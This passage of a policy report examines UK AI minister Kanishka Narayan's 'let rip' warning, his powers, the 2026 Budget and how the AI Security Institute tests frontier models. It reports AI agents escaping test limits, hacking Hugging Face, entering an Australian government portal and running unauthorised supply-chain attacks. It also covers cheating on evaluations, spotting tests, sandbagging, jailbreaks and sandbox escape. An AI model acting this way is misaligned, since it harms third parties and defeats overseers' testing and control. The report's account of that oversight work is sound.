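# The UK AI minister's warning that tech tycoons must not "let rip" with AI

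## The warning of October 2026 and the minister who gave it

On 24 October 2026 the Press Association, Britain's national news agency, reported a warning from Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for artificial intelligence, that technology tycoons must not "let rip" with AI. In British English, to let rip is to act with full force and no restraint. The government wanted the people who supply most of Britain's AI to have less freedom, but it also wanted more AI in the country. The agency linked the warning to a plan by John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), to put more public money into the technology in his Budget four days later.

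Only part of the wording is Narayan's. *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* (Hughes and Lloyd, 2026) puts only "let rip" in quotation marks in its headline and opening line. The headline, as the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru ran it, has "tycoons", while the opening line has "barons". Both nouns are almost certainly the journalists' choice, and "must not be allowed" is their paraphrase too.

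Narayan had used language at least as sharp a day earlier. On 23 October the BBC released an interview with him on *Political Thinking*, Nick Robinson's long-form podcast. The episode was titled "We can't leave it to tech bros and oligarchs", according to its listing on the podcast directory moon.fm (2026). *AI minister hints at Budget measures as UK weighs tougher tech rules* (Koopman, 2026), in the London business paper City AM, quotes the line more fully, with Narayan arguing that the "British public and democracy has to assert power". "Tech bro" is a mocking name for the young, rich and self-assured men of Silicon Valley, and "oligarch" suggests someone who has turned wealth into political power. Neither term names a person, but the natural reading is that he meant the founders and chief executives who control the largest AI companies, most of them American.

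In the same interview Narayan played down "pulling the lever of regulation" and emphasised "building capability and capacity in the state", by which he meant public expertise and British-made technology, so his warning was not a promise of strict new law. Britain, he said, was "currently totally reliant on other countries for essential bits of technology". Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that three weeks earlier he had complained of too much gloom in Parliament and asked for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism". But Koopman reported that ministers were also considering tougher measures that October, including compulsory reporting of serious incidents and stronger powers to test advanced models before release.

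### Kanishka Narayan

Narayan comes from the financial side of the industry he was warning about. Born in India, he grew up in South Wales, for a time in a one-bedroom flat in Cardiff where he slept on the floor, and went on to the English private school Eton. According to SXSW London's *Kanishka Narayan MP*, he later advised company boards and finance ministries at the investment bank Lazard, and advised and invested in climate and financial-technology start-ups in Europe and the United States. He was also a senior adviser in the Cabinet Office, and later led on technology policy for Labour's front bench.

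He entered Parliament in July 2024 as the Labour member for Vale of Glamorgan, and told Eastern Eye, a British Asian weekly, that he "gave it all up" then to avoid any conflict of interest. On 7 September 2025 he became a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, a profile in the AI policy publication Transformer, described the 35-year-old as a possible exception to the rule that British ministers know little about their brief.

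That first job was broad. The government's page for it, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, lists six duties, including semiconductors, online safety, intellectual property and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The mood was more bullish than in October 2026. *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*, Crowther's interview with him for Parliament's in-house magazine, had the quotation "We Want To Go Further And Faster" in its headline.

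### What the office can do

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. He abolished DSIT, spread its duties across government, and gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet, the weekly meeting of senior ministers that settles government policy. Narayan, who had already had AI in his title for ten months, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). The trade magazine PCR less precisely called him the country's first minister for AI (Sencicle, 2026, *Narayan appointed UK’s first Minister for AI*).

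British ministers hold one of three main ranks. A secretary of state runs a department and belongs to the cabinet by right, a minister of state comes next, and a parliamentary under-secretary is the most junior. Narayan rose from parliamentary under-secretary to minister of state. He attends cabinet meetings without being a full member, and he has no department of his own. A letter to him from a parliamentary committee, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), gives his address as both the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

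It is debatable whether this is a promotion for AI policy as well as for Narayan. *Kanishka Narayan*, an analysis by Dods Political Intelligence, which monitors Parliament for clients, welcomes the dedicated post as a sign that AI has grown in importance, but reports considerable uncertainty in the technology sector about where the rest of DSIT has gone. Narayan is now closer to the prime minister, but his former ministry, which was built around technology and had a secretary of state whose whole job was to fight for it, no longer exists.

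His powers are mostly those of persuasion and coordination. He can speak for the government on AI, announce policy to Parliament and press other ministers to act. Most of the hard levers are in other hands:

- **Money.** The Treasury, under Healey, decides what AI programmes receive.
- **Statutory powers.** British laws usually confer powers on "the Secretary of State", a rank Narayan does not hold. A minister of state acts in that person's name.
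- **Security.** Dan Jarvis, the security minister, has a separate brief for hostile threats, including those that make use of AI.
- **Enforcement.** Britain has no AI regulator. It relies on existing bodies, each of which applies the law of its own field, and AISI can test models but cannot order a company to do anything.
- **New law.** A bill needs the agreement of cabinet colleagues and then a majority in Parliament.

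An exchange of letters in September gives a glimpse of that last constraint. A minister who wants new legislation normally writes to the rest of the cabinet for consent, so such a letter suggests that a bill may be coming. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he had not written to his colleagues on the subject the week before. He had published an article in *The Times*. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits it to very little. Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, published on openDemocracy, that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go, and even which risks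 they should address.

### Why the warning came four days before a Budget

The Budget is the Chancellor's statement to the House of Commons, normally made once a year, on how the government will tax, borrow and spend. A government with a secure majority in the Commons gets its Budget through, usually with small changes at most, so a measure in it is close to a settled decision. The US president's budget, by contrast, is a request that Congress can ignore.

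Much of a Budget is often public before Budget day. Under the government's own code of conduct, ministers should make their most important announcements to Parliament first, but chancellors of both main parties have long released parts of the Budget early. They do this largely for publicity. Tax changes take up nearly all the coverage on Budget day, so a few hundred million pounds for AI would get a paragraph then, but can lead the news if announced the Saturday before. TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* treats the practice as normal, describing a £100 million government scheme to buy chips from British AI companies, announced on 20 November 2025, as a "Budget teaser".

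The 2026 package followed the pattern closely. City AM's story, *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026), appeared at one minute past midnight on Saturday 24 October, though the page gives an update time of Friday afternoon. That looks like an embargo, under which journalists receive a text early and agree not to publish it until a set time. The Treasury published its own version, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026), at six in the morning, and Nation.Cymru carried the Press Association's report later that morning.

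Narayan's own statement in the Treasury's text has a quite different tone. He praises a planned laboratory for biological threats and says that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". He does not say "let rip" or mention tycoons, barons or oligarchs. The difference is easier to understand given that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, had offered the laboratory up to £200 million in free or prepaid use of their models. The heads of such companies are presumably among the tycoons he was warning about.

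Healey had another reason to keep the official tone friendly. In his first speech as Chancellor, on 7 September, he set a goal of cutting the regulatory burden on business by 25% before the next election, according to *Chancellor hints at Budget measures to encourage growth* (2026), a summary by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body. The same day, Narayan told the Commons that AI systems were increasingly able to act on their own. A government can cut rules in general and add a few for AI, but the two promises conflict whenever it has to decide on a particular new duty.

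### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, so a law that defines frontier AI by a fixed level of ability or cost can soon cover too many models or the wrong ones.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works towards a goal by taking an action, such as running a program or sending a message, and using the result to choose the next one. It may repeat this hundreds of times before a person checks. In the autumn of 2026, the government worried mostly about agents. In July, according to the House of Commons letter, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits set for them in a test. Narayan's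 written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), asks the country to prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions".

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add safeguards later, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, other people hold copies that it cannot control or recall. A warning to tycoons therefore has less effect on models whose weights are already public.

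*Compute*, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, is expensive. Liz Kendall, technology secretary under Starmer, said in a speech that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year before (Kaye, *Britain must shape AI future*). If that figure is about right, it supports talk of "barons" better than anything in the remark itself. This concentration also explains why ministers who complain about it keep asking for more data centres at home. In November Healey said that Britain had to develop more of them and that he would back those that benefited their communities, but he warned against a "free-for-all" (Chris Jarvis, 2026, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*).

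### The sequence of events in 2026

- **8 July:** A House of Commons committee questions Narayan, still a junior minister, about reliance on the United States, which had recently delayed British access to some advanced models.
- **July:** OpenAI agents escape their test limits. Burnham takes office, abolishes DSIT and brings Narayan to the cabinet table; Stanciuc reports the change on 21 July.
- **4 September:** A Commons committee writes to Narayan about the OpenAI incident.
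- **7 September:** Narayan makes a statement to the Commons on AI agents. Healey gives his pre-Budget speech.
- **23 September:** Narayan tells Byrne's committee that all options on regulation remain open.
- **28 September:** Narayan says that the risks have grown and that countries must build up their defences, in remarks to *Fortune* relayed by Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*.
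- **1 October:** Politics Home publishes his complaint about "doomerism".
- **12 October:** Narayan speaks at Imperial College London and sends Parliament his written statement. City AM's headline is *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* (2026).
- **23 October:** The BBC releases the *Political Thinking* interview, shortly after the government's science advisers warn about Britain's position in AI.
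- **24 October:** The Treasury announces its AI package. The Press Association reports the "let rip" remark.
- **28 October:** Healey presents the Budget, with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms by the count of Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*.
- **13 November:** Left Foot Forward, a left-wing news site, publishes Healey's comments on data centres.

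## What the minister asks of AI companies, and why

Twelve days before the "let rip" story, Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London that explains his thinking much better than the remark does. He wanted the state to build its own expertise in AI, and he wanted developers to hold back any system they could not control. He had no power to make developers do this, so a lot depends on how good his argument is and how consistently he has held to it.

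### The factory argument

Narayan (2026) began *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* with child labour. Two centuries ago, children worked in horrifying conditions in British mills, although Parliament had passed laws to protect them. Those laws achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan admitted that four was far too few, but he thought the inspectorate established an important principle.

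His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A new technology can shift power towards the people who own it and leave others to bear the costs.
2. When that happens, government has a duty to protect those who bear the costs.
3. Laws alone do not protect them. The state also needs people who understand the technology well enough to act.
4. AI is shifting power in this way.

He concluded that Britain needs expert institutions as well as laws. He mainly meant AISI, which he said has over a hundred technical experts.

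The argument depends mostly on the third step, and the history supports it. Before 1833, enforcement fell largely to local magistrates, who were often on good terms with the mill owners. If anything, AI needs expert inspectors more than cotton did, because anyone could see a child at a machine, but nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do when given a task. AISI is also better staffed, with a hundred-odd people for a handful of frontier developers, whereas each factory inspector had hundreds of mills.

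But the inspectors of 1833 had legal powers. The Factory Act of that year barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children, and let inspectors enter a working mill and question the people in it. Experts would have been much less useful if mill owners could have refused them entry. AISI is in roughly that position, since it tests a model only when the developer lets it. So the analogy supports combining expertise with legal powers, which is more than Narayan had been willing to promise.

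The mills also stood on British soil, so an owner who broke the law faced a British court and could hardly move the building. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that most developers of the leading AI models are outside British jurisdiction. (Google DeepMind is a partial exception, with its headquarters in London and an American parent.) Narayan accepted much of this. He said no country can be "an isolated island" because developers distribute capable models openly. Inspecting a model is of little use once thousands of people have downloaded it.

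The analogy holds better when a foreign company wants British users. In the speech, Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He also said he had helped stand up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Elon Musk, and that the British position had prevailed. In cases like these, the harm happens in Britain and the company has something to lose there, but neither is true when a model does damage abroad while its developer is still testing it.

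An inspector also needs something to check. The 1833 limits covered ages and hours, and even age was hard to verify. Civil registration of births did not begin until 1837, so surgeons had to certify that a child looked old enough. There is not yet an agreed measure of whether an AI system is under control. Narayan said that AISI would publish an initial view that afternoon of where technical standards most needed progress, which is a sensible start. In October 2026, Britain had inspectors of a sort, but they had no right of entry and no rule to enforce.

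### The incidents of 2026

The speech followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test limits in July went on to hack Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download AI models. Anthropic and AISI also reported cases in which agents left alone with a task for hours or days took consequential actions their operators had not intended.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's reading of these events on 7 September. He wrote that all of them arose in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that in some cases the developers had set up the test environments wrongly. He added that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". That is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the incidents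 came more from carelessness than from some new and uncontrollable power. But it is also quite damning that the companies that understand these systems best, and the government body that checks them, had not followed existing advice.

Later in the same statement, Narayan wrote that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. If so, good ordinary defences were not enough and the failure that mattered was at the developer's end, which is an argument for putting duties on developers. Yet most of the measures he listed were for defenders, including guidance, funding and a bill on the security of essential services, and he promised no new legal duty on the developers of frontier models. Three days before the statement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked him in a letter published by the House of Commons whether voluntary commitments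 from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face breach.

The minister did explain why waiting was risky. AISI had found in May that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, so a safeguard that is adequate when a company designs it may be inadequate by the time a bill becomes law.

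*Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026), a report in Imperial's student newspaper, describes how an OpenAI agent accessed files on an Australian government portal in June while researching health statistics. OpenAI did not tell Australian officials until September. It said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. On 26 September, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure test environment again the previous weekend, and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The headline still appeared beside the magazine's interview with Narayan two days later, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026).

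A repeat within about two months is harder to excuse than the first incident. After July, OpenAI knew that its agents could get out and had every reason to fix the problem. Either the fix failed or the newer agents were too capable for it.

### Three demands on developers

In his speech at Imperial, Narayan asked developers to heed scientists' warnings, to investigate when a system behaves unexpectedly, and not to release what they cannot control. Koopman had reported in a preview that morning that Narayan would also press companies to report incidents, which ministers were considering making a legal duty. The demands had no legal force, but they give some idea of what the government thinks a responsible company does.

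**Heeding warnings.** In the week before the speech, three former OpenAI safety researchers accused the company of dismissing them for raising concerns about the technology. OpenAI denied this, saying that an internal investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers' warnings. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because the company holds the evidence. Either way, the dispute does damage, because researchers elsewhere who are wondering whether to speak up will notice that three people who did so lost their jobs. Asking companies to listen does little for those researchers. Legal protection would help them more, and *Guardrails for growth*, a paper by MPs, lists weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

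**Investigating unexpected behaviour.** This is probably the most useful of the three, since all the incidents that Narayan described to Parliament happened before release. AISI is a fair example of how to do it. When it detected its own incident, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. That incident also weakens the factory analogy a little, because the inspectors of 1833 did not have such incidents themselves. The Australian case shows the limits of a voluntary approach. OpenAI may well have investigated promptly, but the government whose portal an agent had entered did not hear about it for about three months.

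Carrillo quotes Narayan as saying "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This is clear and blunt, but the developer decides what counts as adequate and has a large financial stake in the answer. MPs on the business committee put the lack of defined risk thresholds first in their list of gaps, and also noted that no British authority has the power to halt a deployment.

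Companies sometimes hold back without being ordered to. OpenAI halted the roll-out of one new model over safety concerns, a decision discussed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. But a company that took the demand literally might have to hold back far more. On 30 November AISI advised the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Without that proof, nobody can show that control is adequate, at least for the next generation of models. Narayan may not have meant anything so strict, but he did not say what would count as adequate control.

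Holding back a release would not have prevented the summer's incidents, because the agents involved were being tested inside companies and a government institute. A rule aimed at these incidents would have to cover what developers do with a model internally, which is the activity Britain is worst placed to see.

Narayan's factory argument also covers much wider harms than his three demands address. The children in the mills were workers, and he spoke at Imperial about people's anxiety over their jobs. Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan* reports that in the summer he called worries about jobs justified. Yet he asked companies for nothing on employment, and instead promised that the government would never leave working people to bear the burden of the change. That makes the state responsible, and the promise will be very expensive to keep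 if AI displaces many workers.

### How far his position has moved

Narayan took loss of control seriously, at least on paper, well before the incidents. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from December 2025, he acknowledged that models might behave in unintended ways and that people might lose control of advanced systems as a result (Narayan, 2025). In May 2026, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, he told the Commons that to make sure developers built AI responsibly, the government was building expertise in AISI, helping to create an industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulating AI "at the point of use". This kind of regulation applies to the hospital or bank that uses an AI system, under the rules of its own sector, and requires almost nothing of a developer in California.

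Narayan gave his most candid account on 8 July, in evidence to MPs published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, read him a line from a government study of possible futures about "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan called that "a pretty low-probability scenario", but said he took it very seriously because the impact would be so high. He agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop the release of dangerous models, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, many of them open-weight. He said the country therefore had to prepare for "resilience and hardness against these risks, rather than total containment".

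This is the core of his position, and he has kept to it. If the models are coming whatever Britain does, officials do more good by spending time and money on making hospitals, banks and power stations harder to attack than on trying to block the models. The weakness of this argument is that hardening works much better against some dangers than others. It can help a good deal with cyberattacks and somewhat with biological threats, but much less with an AI system that has escaped human control and is more capable than the people defending against it, which is the case that "existential" refers to.

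His position on legislation has shifted somewhat. In July he called it "secondary to the outcome that we want", but did not rule it out. In his September letter to Liam Byrne's committee, sent with his *Times* article as a statement of the government's approach, Narayan (2026) wrote about examining how "existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond. At Imperial he promised to use every power available and to "legislate wherever necessary". This language is firmer, but the promise depends entirely on what he considers necessary.

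His position on testing has changed mostly in emphasis. In July he offered AISI's early look at new models as the main reassurance he could give the public, but he also told MPs that Britain could not rely on assessing models alone. Two and a half months of incidents then made that caveat more important than the reassurance, and by the Labour Party conference in late September he was telling Ahmed that "testing is good but clearly insufficient".

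Narayan's position is difficult to keep consistent on the question of extinction. That question had become unavoidable after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, wrote on X that the technology's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The post had 175 million views, according to *Fortune*. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10%. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Parliament invited Coxon to give evidence. Asked about the claim at the conference, Narayan said that when people in the labs are very worried "you have to take that seriously". He then said he was much more focused on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and models that exceed their instructions. He thought the "logical loops" needed to turn these into an existential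 question were "quite significant and severe".

Three days later Politics Home published the minister's complaint about "doomerism" in Westminster. Eleven days after that, at Imperial, he spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and of machines that leave human beings in charge. On 2 December the Press Association reported that he had suggested he was worried about possible human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*).

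These statements do not strictly contradict each other. A person can think an outcome unlikely, worry about it anyway, and find other people's gloom excessive. Transformer had described him as "certainly not a 'doomer'" but familiar with the arguments about AI safety, which fits everything he has said since. Still, he made a large shift in nine weeks, from complaining about doomerism to sharing some of the doomers' main worry.

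It is hard to know how much of this was a change of mind, because Narayan has never given a number. The government's line, however, had clearly changed. Two days before the December report, Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems could build and improve themselves with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes this view to Burnham's conversations with AISI and the heads of AI labs. A minister who attends cabinet can hardly keep calling such fears overblown once the prime minister has voiced them. It is also plausible that AISI's briefing persuaded Narayan on its merits, and both explanations could be true.

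He has been more accurate about the nearer danger of cyber attacks. At Imperial he warned that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". Six weeks later attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits and pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigations were still going on when he spoke.

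### What the companies' leaders were asking for

In the autumn of 2026 several of the most prominent tech tycoons were calling for restraint, though "let rip" suggests they want to be left alone. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to "slow the pace" of gains in AI capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward".

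Amodei later turned this into specific requests to government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 2026, he proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the labs. Governments could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposed a general pause. On training, these proposals from the head of an AI company go further than anything Narayan demanded at Imperial. The minister asked companies not to release systems they could not control.

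A company might want this because if it slows down alone, it loses customers and researchers to its competitors. Even a chief executive who is frightened of the technology therefore has a motive to keep going. A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage of being cautious. On this view, the leaders are asking governments to solve a problem they cannot solve among themselves.

The less generous explanation is that strict rules suit companies already ahead, because newcomers find it harder to afford compliance. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues for taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become an excuse for entrenching American labs or escalating rivalry with China. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whom a rule would hurt. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model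 would mainly affect the leaders, since few others have such a model, while expensive assessments would burden small firms more. Amodei's list includes both kinds of rule, so it would be a mistake to accept or reject it whole.

The leaders' calls also require little of them until somebody acts. In mid-September King Charles gathered AI chiefs at a summit in Scotland and warned them of existential dangers. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that they made no commitments. So Narayan's suspicion of the tycoons is reasonable even if they mean what they say, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still race until everyone does.

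Donald Trump, rather than an AI tycoon, was arguably the chief opponent of restraint that autumn. Ahmed reported that Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax and warned that controlling the pace of American labs would give China a significant advantage. Burnham took a gentle line with the companies. On 28 November he pressed Amodei and Hassabis on how concerned they were about the pace of progress. On 30 November he asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, whereas Amodei wanted outside testing to be compulsory.

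## How Britain tests advanced AI without power to demand access

The help Burnham offered would come from AISI. Ministers rely heavily on it to assess the risks, even though it can access unreleased models only when their developers agree.

The AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November he announced the institute, first called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The Labour government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, and the institute later described its new remit as clearer and more focused. In practice,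 it concentrated on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and left questions like bias to others.

AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, compared with the hundred or more that Narayan claimed in October 2026. The government started this work in 2023 with £100 million, and the 2026 Budget adds £120 million. By December 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson called AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", as quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

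### How a test works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot test every system, so it concentrates on those likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models available, as it explained in October 2024. It then needs the developer to give it access. The model usually stays on the company's servers and testers send it tasks remotely, much as a paying customer would, though they may be using an unfinished version. In November 2025, for instance, AISI published findings from a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testers learn most if they can also use a version with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

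The testers want to know what a model can do and how hard its safeguards are to beat. To test the safeguards, they look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. Computer Weekly reported in December 2025 that AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. That improvement would put off a casual troublemaker, though probably not a hostile state that could spend a week on it.

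The tests of ability cover a few severe risks. For cyberattacks, AISI gives models hacking puzzles and simulated break-ins. For biological and chemical weapons, it studies how much a model could help someone do work that normally takes expert knowledge. In October 2026 it published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. Developers sometimes restrict who can use such tools, but the restriction is much less effective if an agent can rebuild the tool from the scientific paper describing it.

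Loss of control is harder to test because nobody can safely stage a real case. AISI therefore tests for the skills an AI system would need to evade oversight, such as copying itself to other machines or breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It has also examined whether models assigned to AI safety research would sabotage it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its results to the developer first. Narayan, quoted in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the aim as working directly with companies to find weaknesses and fix them "before they are widely used". The public gets less detail. AISI publishes short accounts of its work on some named models, but its main public document, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes trends across two years of testing. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* explains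 that the institute does not publish its methods in full. There are good reasons to withhold some of this information, since a complete test of how to attack a network would help attackers, and a developer could train its next model on the answers. However, outsiders have to trust much of what AISI reports because they cannot check it themselves.

If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees, the developer decides. AISI can argue in private, warn ministers or publish what it found. Publication would probably worry a company most, but the company could respond by withholding its next model, so AISI has to weigh each dispute against the risk of losing future access.

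### What the tests of 2026 found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges for its more realistic cyber tests. These are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The model has to carry out a long sequence of dependent steps, as a real intruder would. *Updates on AISI's work*, published by the institute, describes a trial of seven language models on two ranges. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better on these simulations than earlier models had. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one from start to finish. A simulated network with no defenders is an easier target than a real one, so these results do not mean that either model could take over a well-run bank, but they do suggest that badly defended organisations are at greater risk than they were a year earlier.

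In September AISI examined behaviour as well as ability. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulations to see how often it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with widely used software so that one break-in can reach everyone who relies on it. GPT-6 Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. The behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. In October AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during an incident in AISI's own testing that summer.

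AISI doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model, because it can download a copy. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. But the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. AISI found that two other recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

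This is perhaps the best argument for testing models before release, even without the power to block them. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a dangerous ability that AISI finds in a closed American model in January will be available to anyone with enough computing power by about the summer. Early testing gives hospitals and banks those months to prepare, which fits Narayan's preference for hardening the country over containing the models.

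### Why a test result can mislead

A score can be too high because the model cheated, meaning it reached the goal by a route the testers did not intend. For example, it might find the answer left exposed instead of carrying out the break-in. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who look only at the final score would credit the model with a skill it had not shown, although skill at finding loopholes is also a concern.

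A test score can also understate a model's ability, because an agent given more compute can try more approaches. AISI found that raising the usual compute limits changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A tester with a small budget may therefore pass a model that would be dangerous if used by someone willing to spend more.

Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. In an experiment published in April, AISI put an open-source agent inside one of its sandboxes and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model with that much information could behave well for testers and differently for customers, so good behaviour in a test does not prove good behaviour elsewhere. AISI has run exercises to see which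 methods catch a model that deliberately underperforms.

The tests can also be dangerous. In the incident AISI reported in August, its staff had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened the controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body. A trade-off will remain, because a tightly sealed test is safer but less like the world in which criminals would use the model.

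### Why companies agree to it

Sunak gave AISI no legal powers because he wanted the state to understand the technology before writing rules for it. His Labour successors had not added any by early December 2026, though ministers were considering a legal right of access. AISI therefore depends on foreign companies agreeing to share their unreleased products.

Companies give AISI access partly because its findings are useful to them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an essay sympathetic to the institute that calls for it to do more, reports that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. A company would much rather learn of a jailbreak from AISI than from a newspaper. A state tester can also draw on knowledge that private firms lack. For example, an expert with access to secret intelligence on weapons can tell whether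 a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous or only sounds dangerous, which a company's own staff may be unable to judge.

Developers also have a reputational reason to cooperate, because an independent government test is more credible to customers and politicians than a company's own claim that its model is safe. Cooperating makes it harder, too, for ministers to argue that they need a law. That motive lasts only while a law seems possible, so the government weakens AISI's bargaining position whenever it sounds too relaxed about regulation.

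Cooperation with the United States has also helped. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models together, and that year they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. One joint test is less trouble for a company than two separate ones. Both countries also belong to a network of ten members that finished its first guidance on good testing in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

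These arrangements can give AISI extensive access inside a company. AISI has tested the monitors that frontier developers use internally to watch their own AI systems. A law written in general terms might well have secured less access.

### Seventeen days in the autumn

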